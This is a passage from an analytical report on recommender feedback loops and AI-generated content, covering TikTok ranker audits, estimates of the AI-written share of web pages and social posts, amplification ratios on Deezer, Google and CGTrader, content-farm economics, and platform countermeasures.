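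Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, studied whether people can correct TikTok's ranker. Using the mobile app, they copied viewing histories so that several accounts with the same past could then behave differently. The topics were cooking, fitness and sports betting. Skipping videos on a topic made it appear less, and marking them "Not Interested" usually reduced it more, although that button is hard to find. When accounts began watching the topic again, it often dominated their feeds again, though less so for betting than for cooking or fitness. Users can therefore give a ranker better information than clicks alone provide, but a few later views may outweigh it.

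### Why older audits may not hold

An audit describes one platform at one time. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat audits from several years earlier. The attempt took about nine person-months. One audit's code was incomplete and another's was no longer available. TikTok had since added many advertisements and livestreams, and it banned 20 of their automated accounts during or after the study.

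Several findings had changed. In the earlier work, following a creator had the strongest effect on recommendations, but now watching a video for longer did. The average similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had also fallen, from 35% to about 10%. TikTok may have changed its ranker, or the pool of videos may have become more varied. Without the original data, Mosnar and colleagues could not tell which.

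The apparent effect of location on the feed also depended on how shared hashtags were measured. By one measure, accounts in other countries mostly had less than a tenth as much in common with US accounts as the US accounts had with each other, which suggests a very large effect. The effect looked moderate by a more lenient measure, with an overlap of about 65% between foreign and US accounts and 80% to 90% among US accounts.

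The most serious problem is that TikTok's ranker may never have received most of the accounts' likes and follows. When the researchers requested the accounts' records from TikTok under European privacy law, the viewing histories were nearly complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary users' records also lacked likes and follows made on the website but included those made in the app. If the ranker never received these signals, a weak effect of liking or following wouldn't show how it treats them. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so their accounts may have influenced the ranker only by watching. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the problem by using the app.

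### Whether creators respond

Evidence about creators is much scarcer. Chan's *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* describes the most direct test, a randomized experiment on one of the world's largest video-sharing platforms. For some users, the recommender left out a group of highly popular creators. Those users spent 1.34% less time watching videos but uploaded 2.71% more of their own.

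A platform that optimized only watch time would keep recommending popular creators, so it would get about 2.6% fewer uploads. Engagement ranking can thus reduce human contributions even if everything it recommends is good. Chan's model of the trade-off implies that platforms would often do better to recommend less popular creators.

However, the experiment changed what people watched, not how widely their own videos spread. People may have uploaded more because they had more time, or because ordinary creators made posting seem less daunting. Neither explanation would show that creators copy what the ranker rewards, as link 2 requires. The experiment also measured only the number of videos uploaded, not their quality or subject.

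Creators try to work out what rankers promote, but they can be wrong. Many believe that TikTok "shadow bans" political posts, secretly showing them to fewer people. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites research in which creators changed what they posted to test or avoid suspected penalties. It also cites a US survey in which 44% of users who thought they had been shadow banned had inferred it from a drop in engagement.

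Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. When they treated the hourly records as independent, one side of an issue appeared to get far fewer views per follower, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But they had about 8,300 records per account, most of which repeated the same information. When they compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. The side that had seemed disadvantaged had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic.

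The comparison could have detected a moderate or large penalty, but not a small one. Posts critical of Trump or supportive of Palestinians also drew more reactions per view, yet they reached no more people per follower. An engagement ranker might be expected to spread such posts further, so a penalty could have cancelled that advantage and left their reach equal.

Creators who respond to an imagined penalty still change the pool of content, though not in the direction one would predict from the ranker's formula. This makes link 2 hard to infer from trends in what people post. Experiments on users' feeds can't provide the evidence either because, as Milli and colleagues note, they leave out changes in what creators produce. None of the experiments described here tested the link directly by randomly changing how the ranker rewards some creators' posts and then tracking what those creators make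 next.

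## How much of what is published is AI-generated

The third link in the feedback loop is a change in what gets published. The simplest measure of this is the supply share, the fraction of published items that are AI-generated. Recent estimates for the web range from 10% of pages to half of new articles. The estimates differ mostly because they cover different things, and partly because of errors in AI-text detection software.

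### From flagged pages to a true share

Nobody records which web pages AI wrote, so researchers rely on detectors. Some detectors are classifiers trained on texts of known origin to recognize the word choices and sentence patterns typical of AI. Others, such as Binoculars, need no labelled examples and instead measure how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, because AI writing tends to be more predictable than human writing. Both kinds give each text a score, and researchers choose a cutoff beyond which they count the text as AI-generated.

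Any cutoff produces two kinds of error. The detector flags some human texts (the false-positive rate), and it catches only some of the AI texts (its sensitivity). So

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

which rearranges to

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of pages as AI-generated, with a false-positive rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%. The true share is (12 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 12.8%, which is close to 12% because the two errors nearly cancel. If the false-positive rate were 5%, the true share would be 9.3%. If the false-positive rate were still 2% but the sensitivity were 40%, it would be 26%.

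False positives matter most when AI text is rare. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives the example of a web where 5% of sites are mostly AI-written. Even if a detector caught all of them, with a 1% false-positive rate about one in six of the sites it flagged would be false positives.

The correction is accurate only if both error rates are, and laboratory tests can get both wrong. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used Open Pangram, a free classifier from the detection company Pangram, with a cutoff that flagged 1% of the human texts in a standard English test collection. On web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text to find, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have caused them. Pangram's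 paid detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same years, so the free one probably had not found real AI text.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a labelled sample of today's AI-written web pages. In test collections, Open Pangram caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts and 94% of texts that people wrote with a model, but only 36% of AI texts in other languages.

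### A quarter of web pages

Visokay and colleagues drew their pages from the Common Crawl archive, which also supplies much of the training data for language models. They sampled 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains in 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. Each page had at least 500 characters of main text. The detector Open Pangram scored every page, and a second detector, Binoculars, also scored those containing English. A statistical model estimated the true AI-generated share and the detectors' error rates together. Its false-positive estimates came mainly from the 30 crawls before 2022 and could differ by language, text length, type of domain and how well linked the domain was.

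By August 2026, an estimated 23.6% of pages (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%) contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The second figure is less certain because only one detector scored those pages, and it misses most AI text in languages other than English.

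The narrow interval understates the uncertainty. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, almost every version of their model gave an estimate between 22.3% and 24.2%. But when they let the false-positive rate drift gradually in a smaller trial, the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how freely the rate could drift. The data could not show which assumption was right, because a rise in flagged pages can mean either more AI text or more false alarms. The second detector, Binoculars, does little to resolve this, since in the latest crawls it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

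Other evidence makes it unlikely that false alarms explain most of the rise. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), includes a check with another of Pangram's paid detectors, which flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT and also found a steady increase afterwards. The study also counted habits of style, which requires no detector. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes roughly doubled between early 2023 and early 2026, from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though they remained rare. People may have picked up some of these habits from chatbots, so the counts support a large rise in AI text but don't establish its exact size.

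### Mostly on sites that few others link to

Visokay and colleagues also sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how important those domains are. The score can be read as the share of time someone following links at random would spend on a domain. The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The two lowest tiers hold 99% of domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant.

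AI text was least common in the top tier, at 11.6% of pages, and most common in the lowest, at 27.5%. The gap hardly changed when the researchers gave every tier the same mix of languages, text lengths and domain types.

The two lowest tiers account for 78.8% of the increase in AI text since December 2021, largely because they hold 70.5% of the pages. AI text also spread faster there, with its share rising about 24 percentage points, compared with 16 points in the other tiers. News follows a similar pattern. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in summer 2025, which detected AI use in about 9% of them, mostly at small local outlets.

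The published figures for the tiers therefore imply that a person who followed links at random would find AI text on roughly 16% to 21% of pages, rather than the 24% that the page count suggests. People mostly reach pages through search engines, feeds and bookmarks instead, but the calculation shows that supply and exposure can differ even before any ranker is involved.

### Why other counts differ

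| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The subset dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
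| He and Govindan | English-language sites first archived in early 2026 | 21% |

Only Visokay and colleagues corrected for both false positives and false negatives. Their figure for English is three times as high as Pew's, but the correction is not the main reason. If Pew's detector had a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72%, the same correction would raise Pew's figure from 10% to only about 13%.

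A bigger difference is which pages each study counted. Pew sampled 10,000 random English pages per crawl with no minimum length, so its sample includes pages with hardly any prose. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with enough text, which were 58% of the pages in Common Crawl. If none of the remaining pages contained AI text, their 33% for English would become about 19% of all pages. They estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's figure, but Pew's figure is 10%, which is below the range.

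The choice of cutoff may explain some of the remaining difference. Both teams used the same free classifier, but Pew Research Center chose a cutoff that made its results match those of the paid classifier. At that cutoff, it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. A stricter cutoff raises fewer false alarms but misses more lightly edited text.

The two studies agree better on where AI text is.

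| Type of domain | Visokay and colleagues, corrected, August 2026 | Pew, uncorrected, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Pew's estimate for government sites is based on about five flagged pages out of 669, so the more than sevenfold difference in the last row is unreliable.

Pew's higher figure, 35%, covers only recent pages. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a publication date, which leaves at most 1,500 pages per crawl, and these may not resemble undated ones. Pew notes that a separate study of newly published websites in the Internet Archive also found 35%.

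### Half of new articles

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers a narrower group of 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, each at least 100 words long and dated between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if AI had written or assisted with most of it. The AI-generated share rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, then stayed near 50% from early 2025 to early 2026.

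Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, which wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated and missed less than 5% of test articles written by three recent models. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated AI-generated share for early 2026 only from 49.9% to about 49.6%. Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had then rewritten. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* notes that many articles are now neither purely human nor purely AI.

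Graphite's plateau seems to conflict with the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues found. Part of the answer is that Graphite measured a flow of new articles, while Visokay and colleagues measured the stock of pages online. The stock can keep rising while the flow is steady, because new pages contain more AI text than the old ones around them. Roughly,

yearly rise in the stock = share of pages that are new each year × (AI share of new pages − AI share of existing pages)

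This explains why growth continued but not why it sped up. From early 2023 to early 2025, the AI share averaged roughly 35% among new articles and 9% among existing English pages, a gap of 26 points. From then until August 2026, the averages were about 50% and 24%, the same gap. If sites added and replaced pages at a constant rate, the AI share of English pages should have grown equally fast in both periods, but its growth rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

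Articles may not represent other new pages, such as product descriptions and business sites, where AI's share could still be growing. Sites may also be publishing faster. Alternatively, a growing number of false positives could account for some of the apparent acceleration. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise in the stock than for its acceleration.

### Sites made mostly by AI

He and Govindan classified whole websites instead of pages, because a detector's mistakes tend to average out over a site. For each site, they ran the Binoculars detector on 15 pages of English prose and used the spread of scores to decide whether AI had written most of the site. On test sites of known origin, the method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites and missed about 2% of AI ones.

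It classified 7.3% of 117,069 sites archived between 2020 and mid-2026 as mostly AI-written. The share was 2.0% among sites first archived in the second half of 2022. It rose to 25.0% for the first half of 2025, then fell, and was 20.9% for the first half of 2026.

The dip probably appears because the detector misses text from newer AI models. When He and Govindan built 67 new sites in September 2026 with the website company Wix's AI tool, their method recognised none of them. It also missed every test site written by some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's paid detector identified all the Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. In any long series from a single detector, growth can appear to stop because the detector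 fails to recognise text from newer models.

Some older sites have changed owners or publishing practices, and a count of new sites would miss them. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% showed a marked shift towards AI-like scores, about 14 times as many as when the researchers shuffled the dates at random.

### The forecast of 90%

*Facing reality?*, a 2022 report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency, said experts estimated that as much as 90% of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". Its only source for the figure was Nina Schick's 2020 book on deepfakes.

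The 90% forecast was far too high for written web pages. AI had generated about 24% of all pages by August 2026, and about half of new articles. If the share of all pages kept rising by 8.1 points a year, it would not reach 90% until 2034, and it would never reach 90% if people kept writing half of new pages. Europol's definition also covered images, audio and video that AI had generated or altered, which these studies did not count. It did not specify whether 90% referred to all content or only new content, or whether to count items, hours or views, so no measurement could test the forecast exactly.

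### Readers, motives and quality

All these counts give a page that nobody opens the same weight as one that millions read. He and Govindan found one owner with 18 AI-written sites, each on a narrow subject such as eggs, and more than 290,000 posts in total. A few such owners can shift a count of pages without reaching many people. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones but did not measure it. The counts also leave out most social media, because Common Crawl can't collect content behind logins or inside apps, and detectors are unreliable on short posts.

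A detector can't show why somebody published a page either. When He and Govindan looked for motives separately, they found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of the mostly AI-written sites in their web sample, compared with 59.9% of other sites. Many of these AI-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, that had used AI to describe their services. Others depended on advertising. The AI-written sites were less likely to ask for subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%), which suggests they earn money from single visits rather than loyal readers. One group of 32 sites carried no advertising and instead linked to sites that had paid for links to improve their search ranking.

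Those 32 sites are an example of link 2, since their operators were producing text for a ranker. But the supply share also includes pages that may not be meant to win engagement, such as a plumber's AI-written page about boilers. None of these studies measured how much AI text comes from engagement-optimized generators, the quantity that matters most for the loop.

The supply share also doesn't measure quality. The 24% includes both pages that AI wrote and pages that a person wrote and AI edited, and either kind can be accurate or full of errors. We would have to test the content itself to find out whether published pages have become less accurate or less varied.

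Both the quality of new material and the share of it made by humans matter for model training. Amin and colleagues found that learning slows once less than half of each new batch of training data is human-made, and the human-written share of new English articles is now close to half. But developers filter what they collect, and they train on much more than recent articles.

Finally, the AI share of published articles can't show whether people are writing less. Suppose people used to publish 100 articles a day. The AI share would be 50% if they still published 100 and AI added another 100, but it would also be 50% if their output fell to 50 and AI published another 50. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that he worries about what will sustain future models if people stop creating knowledge independently of them.

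## How much of what people see is AI-generated

AI could write half of all new articles and still reach few readers. Its reach depends on the exposure share, the fraction of items actually shown to people that are AI-generated. Comparing this with the supply share gives the amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = exposure share / supply share

If 20% of a site's posts are AI-generated and they get 30% of the views, the ratio of view share to post share is 1.5, so AI posts get more views than the site's average post. If they get 10% of the views, the ratio is 0.5.

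Both shares have to cover the same kind of item over the same period, and the exposure share has to count views, so that a post seen a million times counts for more than one seen once. No platform appears to have published figures that meet these conditions, though the music-streaming service Deezer comes closest.

### Deezer's uploads and streams

Deezer has run an AI detector on its music since early 2025. The company said in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. AI tracks accounted for 1% to 3% of streams. Dividing that share by 50%, the approximate AI share of new tracks on peak days, gives an amplification ratio of 0.02 to 0.06.

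The human audience is probably even smaller, because Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still holds, genuine streams of AI tracks make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, and the ratio is below 0.01.

On the other hand, the comparison is biased against AI music, which is nearly all recent, because total streams include decades of old hits. If recent tracks earned a fifth of all streams, AI's 1% to 3% would be 5% to 15% of the streams of recent tracks. The ratio would then be 0.1 to 0.3, which is several times higher but still well below 1.

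Deezer excludes detected AI tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists, so the low ratio doesn't show how a ranker would treat AI music without that exclusion.

Other services may let more AI music through. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Of the streaming users surveyed, 74% thought they had none. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of listeners would have an AI track without realising it.

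But one AI track is little exposure. If each person's playlists held 500 tracks in total, and 0.17% of all tracks were AI-generated and scattered at random, 57% of people would have at least one.

### What browser extensions find in feeds

Two companies that sell AI detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, have measured social media feeds more directly. Each offers a Chrome extension that labels posts as the user scrolls.

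In *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), GPTZero reported that 18% of the posts its extension scanned on five social networks from July to October 2026 were AI-generated. The extension scanned 43 million distinct posts on nine sites between 23 February and 31 October. Pangram's study, *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026), classified 13.8% of 1,002,627 posts as fully AI-generated. Those posts were all longer than 50 words and came from users who had agreed to share their results.

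The table also includes Pangram's rates by length, from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, and GPTZero's rates for Medium and Substack, from Antipov's *Интернет мёртв, но продолжает писать посты* (2026).

| Site | GPTZero | Pangram, 50 to 250 words | Pangram, over 250 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 33% | 28% | 31% |
| Facebook | 25% | Not covered | Not covered |
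| Substack | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| X | 13% | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | About 5% | 3% | 13% |
| YouTube (text only) | About 5% | Not covered | Not covered |

Both studies found that AI text is common on LinkedIn and rare on Reddit. Pangram's figures for LinkedIn are slightly inconsistent. A third of the scanned items and 62% of the flagged ones came from LinkedIn, which implies an overall rate of about 26% for the site, lower than the rate Pangram gives for either length.

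Post length explains some of the differences between sites. GPTZero flagged 5% of posts of up to 300 characters and 38% of those between 1,000 and 2,000. A network where people mostly write one-line replies will therefore have a low overall rate even if many of its longer posts are AI-generated.

AI's share of the items on a site can differ from its share of what people see. Of the Reddit items that Pangram scanned, about 2% of replies were AI-generated, compared with 11.6% of the posts that start a discussion. Replies made up 72% of the items, but opening posts reach more people. If each opening post got five times as many views as a reply, AI would account for about 8% of views, nearly twice its 4.4% share of items.

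Pangram counts each post that at least one of its users saw, and counts it once regardless of how many saw it. The result therefore falls between a supply share and an exposure share. If 42% of the LinkedIn posts in such a count were AI-generated but got half as many views each as human posts, AI's share of views would be 27%.

The samples are also unusual because they consist of people who installed a detector. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says the figures are probably a lower bound because such people are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. But people whose feeds are full of AI text also have more reason to install a detector, which would bias the figures upwards. Neither extension covers the networks' phone apps.

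Both companies benefit from high estimates. GPTZero's website has a countdown to an entirely AI-generated internet, based on "current AI growth rates", although the AI-generated share in its own study stopped growing in July.

Academic researchers have begun a similar study with a browser extension called *Social AI Feed Detector*. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, the extension scores posts of at least 250 characters on X and LinkedIn for consenting participants and stores the results in a database at Rutgers University. It also records each post's visible engagement counts, which could show whether AI posts get more or less engagement than human ones. Because the extension uses Pangram's detector, the study can check whether Pangram's sample was representative, but not whether the detector is accurate.

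None of these studies gives an amplification ratio, because the AI share of all posts published on these networks is unknown.

### New accounts on TikTok and YouTube

The highest exposure figure is for video. *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, tested what the platforms recommend to new accounts and classified 59% of the videos in TikTok's main feed as AI slop, meaning low-quality, mass-produced AI content. That was about three times YouTube's rate, which implies a rate of about 20% for YouTube.

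A new account avoids the bias of a sample of people who dislike AI content, but it has no viewing history. Kapwing's result is therefore a better guide to a newcomer's first session than to the feed of someone who has used TikTok for years. An earlier audit of TikTok found that even accounts that behave identically can get very different videos. "Slop" is also partly a judgment of quality, so another team could watch the same videos and get a different percentage.

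The test can't show whether TikTok's ranker favours AI videos, because we don't know what share of new TikTok videos are AI-generated. The amplification ratio would be about 2 if 30% of new videos were AI slop, but about 0.7 if 80% were.

### Google's results

Rough estimates of both shares are available for web articles. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It found that AI had generated 14% of the English articles and listicles on those pages, and 7% of those ranked first. A separate Graphite count found that AI generated about half of new articles, so the ratio is about 0.14/0.5, or 0.28.

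Correcting for the detector's errors lowers the share further. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. The true share in Google's results would be (14 − 4.2)/(99.4 − 4.2), or about 10%, and the share in first place would be about 3%. However, Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) notes that the 0.6% is based only on articles written by GPT-4o. The detector may miss more text from other models.

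As with Deezer, the supply figure covers only new items, while Google also ranks old ones. The estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 20% of all English web pages with enough text contained AI writing in mid-2025. Using that figure, the ratio is about 0.5, so AI articles still seem to be underrepresented in Google's results, but perhaps by a factor of two rather than five.

This doesn't mean that Google penalizes AI writing as such. When Graphite compared AI and human pages that ranked for the same search term, the human pages ranked higher on average. But AI text is most common on sites that few others link to, and such sites tend to rank poorly whoever writes them. The result is also compatible with source bias, in which a ranker prefers AI text among items of equal relevance. A ranker with a slight preference of this kind could still show few AI pages because most of them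 are on obscure sites.

Graphite suspects that AI's share of new articles stopped rising because publishers discovered that AI articles do poorly in search, though it did not ask publishers about their reasons. If so, link 2 of the loop can also help the commons, because a ranker that places AI articles low gives publishers little reason to add more of them.

### Sources behind AI answers

Generative search engines are chatbots that search the web and cite the pages they use. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four of them 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Most of the questions came from people who had used earlier AI search tools. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram's detector classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

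| Engine | AI-generated share of cited pages |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The shares for individual engines are probably too low, because their totals appear to include pages the researchers could not read. If the researchers could read the same fraction of each engine's pages, the paper's counts would imply about 37% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

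The estimate of the overall share may also be too low. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. But the researchers could not confirm that AI had written all 105 articles, so the detector's true miss rate may be lower.

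Most of the AI-generated pages the engines cited came from obscure sites. The 25 most-cited domains, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Two thirds of the domains that supplied any AI-generated page supplied just one. An engine that cites a wider range of sites will tend to cite more AI text, unless it can evaluate sites it rarely uses.

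One exception was Factually, a self-described "AI-powered research tool", with 28 AI-generated pages among the citations. A chatbot that cites these pages bases its answer partly on another AI system's answer. Errors can then pass between AI systems without anyone training a model on them, which is faster than the route studied in the model collapse experiments.

The study measures exposure to AI pages but not amplification, because it did not check whether they were overrepresented compared with all pages on the same subjects. It also did not check whether the cited pages were accurate.

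### A marketplace where AI items barely sell

Buyers can limit the spread of AI content even when a platform allows it. CGTrader is a marketplace for 3D models used in games, films and 3D printing. Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Has Spoken*, reports that one in six models on the site is AI-generated, but these bring in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. The average AI-generated model therefore earns about 7% as much as the average model on the site.

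AI-generated models' share of revenue may differ from their share of sales or views. If they cost half as much as human-made ones on average, their share of sales would be 2.2% and the ratio would be 0.13. Customers may also look at many AI-generated models without buying them.

In CGTrader's survey, 20% of buyers said they had tried AI and found it not good enough, and only 4% of those who bought models for 3D printing said AI worked well. A flawed 3D model fails visibly when somebody tries to print it, whereas a person who watches a free, misleading video may never find out that it was misleading.

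| Platform | Supply share | Exposure share | Ratio | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | About 50% of uploads on peak days | 1–3% of streams | 0.02–0.06 | Streams include old music |
| Google | About 50% of new articles | 14% of ranked articles | 0.28 | Results include old articles |
| CGTrader | 17% of models | 1.1% of revenue | 0.07 | Revenue is not views |

All three ratios are below 1, and despite the mismatches, the true ratios are unlikely to be far above it. However, Deezer excludes AI tracks from its recommendations, Google's users search for something specific, and CGTrader's customers pay. None of these is an engagement-ranked feed, where the theory predicts AI content would do best, and the ratio for such feeds is unknown.

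### Why people publish what few will see

A content farm can profit from AI-generated videos even when most of them get almost no views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one video in 1,000 earns $500 and the rest earn nothing, so the average video earns $0.50. Somebody who spends $20 on each video will lose money, but somebody who generates them for $0.10 each will make an average profit of $0.40. On 10,000 videos, that is a profit of $4,000, even though about 9,990 of them earn nothing.

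Content farms can also test variants, like the publisher with fifty headlines. They can publish versions with different opening lines, voices or faces, then make more like the ones the platform's ranker promotes.

The money can come from several places:

- **Creator payments.** Many platforms pay accounts according to the audience they attract. 404 Media's *AI Slop* archive includes a November 2025 article that blames these programmes for turning divisive posts about US politics into a side business for people in other countries.
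- **Sales.** Another article in the archive, from July 2026, describes how a company called Rosabella used AI content to sell supplements on TikTok Shop. The advice for reaching a 50-year-old customer was to "make your avatar 50 years old".
- **Advertising.** Pash (2026), in *LinkedIn found in the deep end of the AI slop pool*, warns that large volumes of AI content that imitates quality can draw advertisers away from premium publishers. That would reduce the income that supports human work, even if readers preferred the publishers.
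- **Royalties.** A music uploader can collect these without any human listeners by having automated accounts play the tracks. Deezer believes that fraud is the main reason people upload fully AI-generated music, and it doesn't pay for streams that it identifies as fraudulent.

Creator payments push generators towards engagement because they reward whatever holds an audience. Tracks uploaded for royalty fraud add to the catalogue but don't need to appeal to listeners, so much of the AI music uploaded to Deezer is probably weak evidence of what engagement-optimized generators would produce.

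Reducing the reach of AI content makes farms unprofitable only if the reduction is large. In the example above, a platform that cut the farm's views by 40% would reduce average earnings from $0.50 to $0.30 per video, still three times the cost. It would have to cut views by 80% to eliminate the profit. Refusing to pay for such videos would eliminate it immediately, but would not stop a company that uses them to sell its own products.

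### What platforms have done

Most large platforms now restrict AI content in some way. The table draws on *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026), *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026), and Deezer's announcements. The information on Deezer's deletions comes from *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026).

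| What the measure changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Recommendations | Snapchat no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed. Deezer excludes AI tracks. |
| Payment | YouTube limits payment for AI copies of other creators' work. X does so for AI deepfakes. |
| Users' choices | Pinterest lets users reduce AI content in their feeds. Deezer plans to let them remove AI music from search results. |
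| Information | TikTok has expanded its labels. Substack lets readers scan posts with Pangram's detector. |
| Supply | Reddit has stepped up enforcement against AI spam. Deezer is deleting tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months. |

Many of the same companies encourage people to generate content with AI. Meta, for example, plans to add generated images and videos to what its users see. LinkedIn built an AI writing tool into its posting page and, as Spero points out, still offered it after announcing it would rank AI-generated posts lower. LinkedIn has since said it will replace the tool with one that only proofreads. These policies can be consistent if a platform wants more AI content but only the kind that users like. The platform still has to tell good AI content from bad, which is harder than detecting AI.

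LinkedIn has published the most specific evidence that its measures worked. In July 2026, it introduced a button for reporting posts that seem like AI slop, and users clicked it more than a million times in two weeks. In August, LinkedIn said that views of what it classifies as slop had fallen by 40% in a few weeks (Rogelberg).

GPTZero's data shows no comparable fall in AI text overall. Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports that the AI share of LinkedIn posts seen by GPTZero's users rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, and averaged 42% from July to October. If views of all AI posts had fallen by 40%, that share would have dropped from 42% to about 30%.

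Both results could be right, because LinkedIn counts only the AI posts that it considers slop. If these were a fifth of all AI posts, cutting them by 40% would reduce the AI share only from 42% to 40%. LinkedIn might then have removed the worst posts while leaving most AI writing in place, which could be good for readers. But LinkedIn defined slop, counted the posts itself and published only the percentage.

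Across all the networks GPTZero covers, the AI share was about 10% when the extension launched and 19% by July, then stayed at 18–19% through October. Antipov reports that GPTZero credits the platforms' measures for stopping the rise. The earlier rise is partly unreliable because the first figure covers three networks and the second covers five. The halt could also have other causes, such as new models that the detector misses or fewer people switching to AI, and there is no comparison group of similar networks without such measures.

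Deezer bans AI tracks from its recommendations but has not published a comparison that isolates the ban's effect. It could compare the playlists of longtime users with those of people who join from other services, but the two groups may have different tastes.

Deleting content can make the amplification ratio misleading. Suppose that AI-generated tracks make up half of a service's catalogue and get 2% of its streams, for a ratio of 0.04. If the service deletes nine tenths of the AI tracks, all of them unplayed, AI's share of the catalogue falls to 9% and the ratio rises to 0.22, even though listeners hear exactly what they heard before. Spotify's removal of 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in a year, which Rogelberg also reports, could have raised such a ratio in the same way, though some of those tracks may not have been AI-generated.

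Smaller platforms may lack the means to respond. When the link-sharing site Digg launched a test version of its new service, spammers arrived within hours because links from Digg still helped pages rank on Google. In March 2026, Digg shut down its app and laid off staff, and its chief executive said the company needed time to deal with the bots.

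## Accuracy, variety and human contribution

Researchers have begun to measure directly whether published content is still accurate and varied and whether people still contribute, though little of their evidence involves engagement ranking. The evidence is strongest for a fall in contributions to one important site, moderate for a loss of variety and weak for a loss of accuracy.

### Six fears about the web

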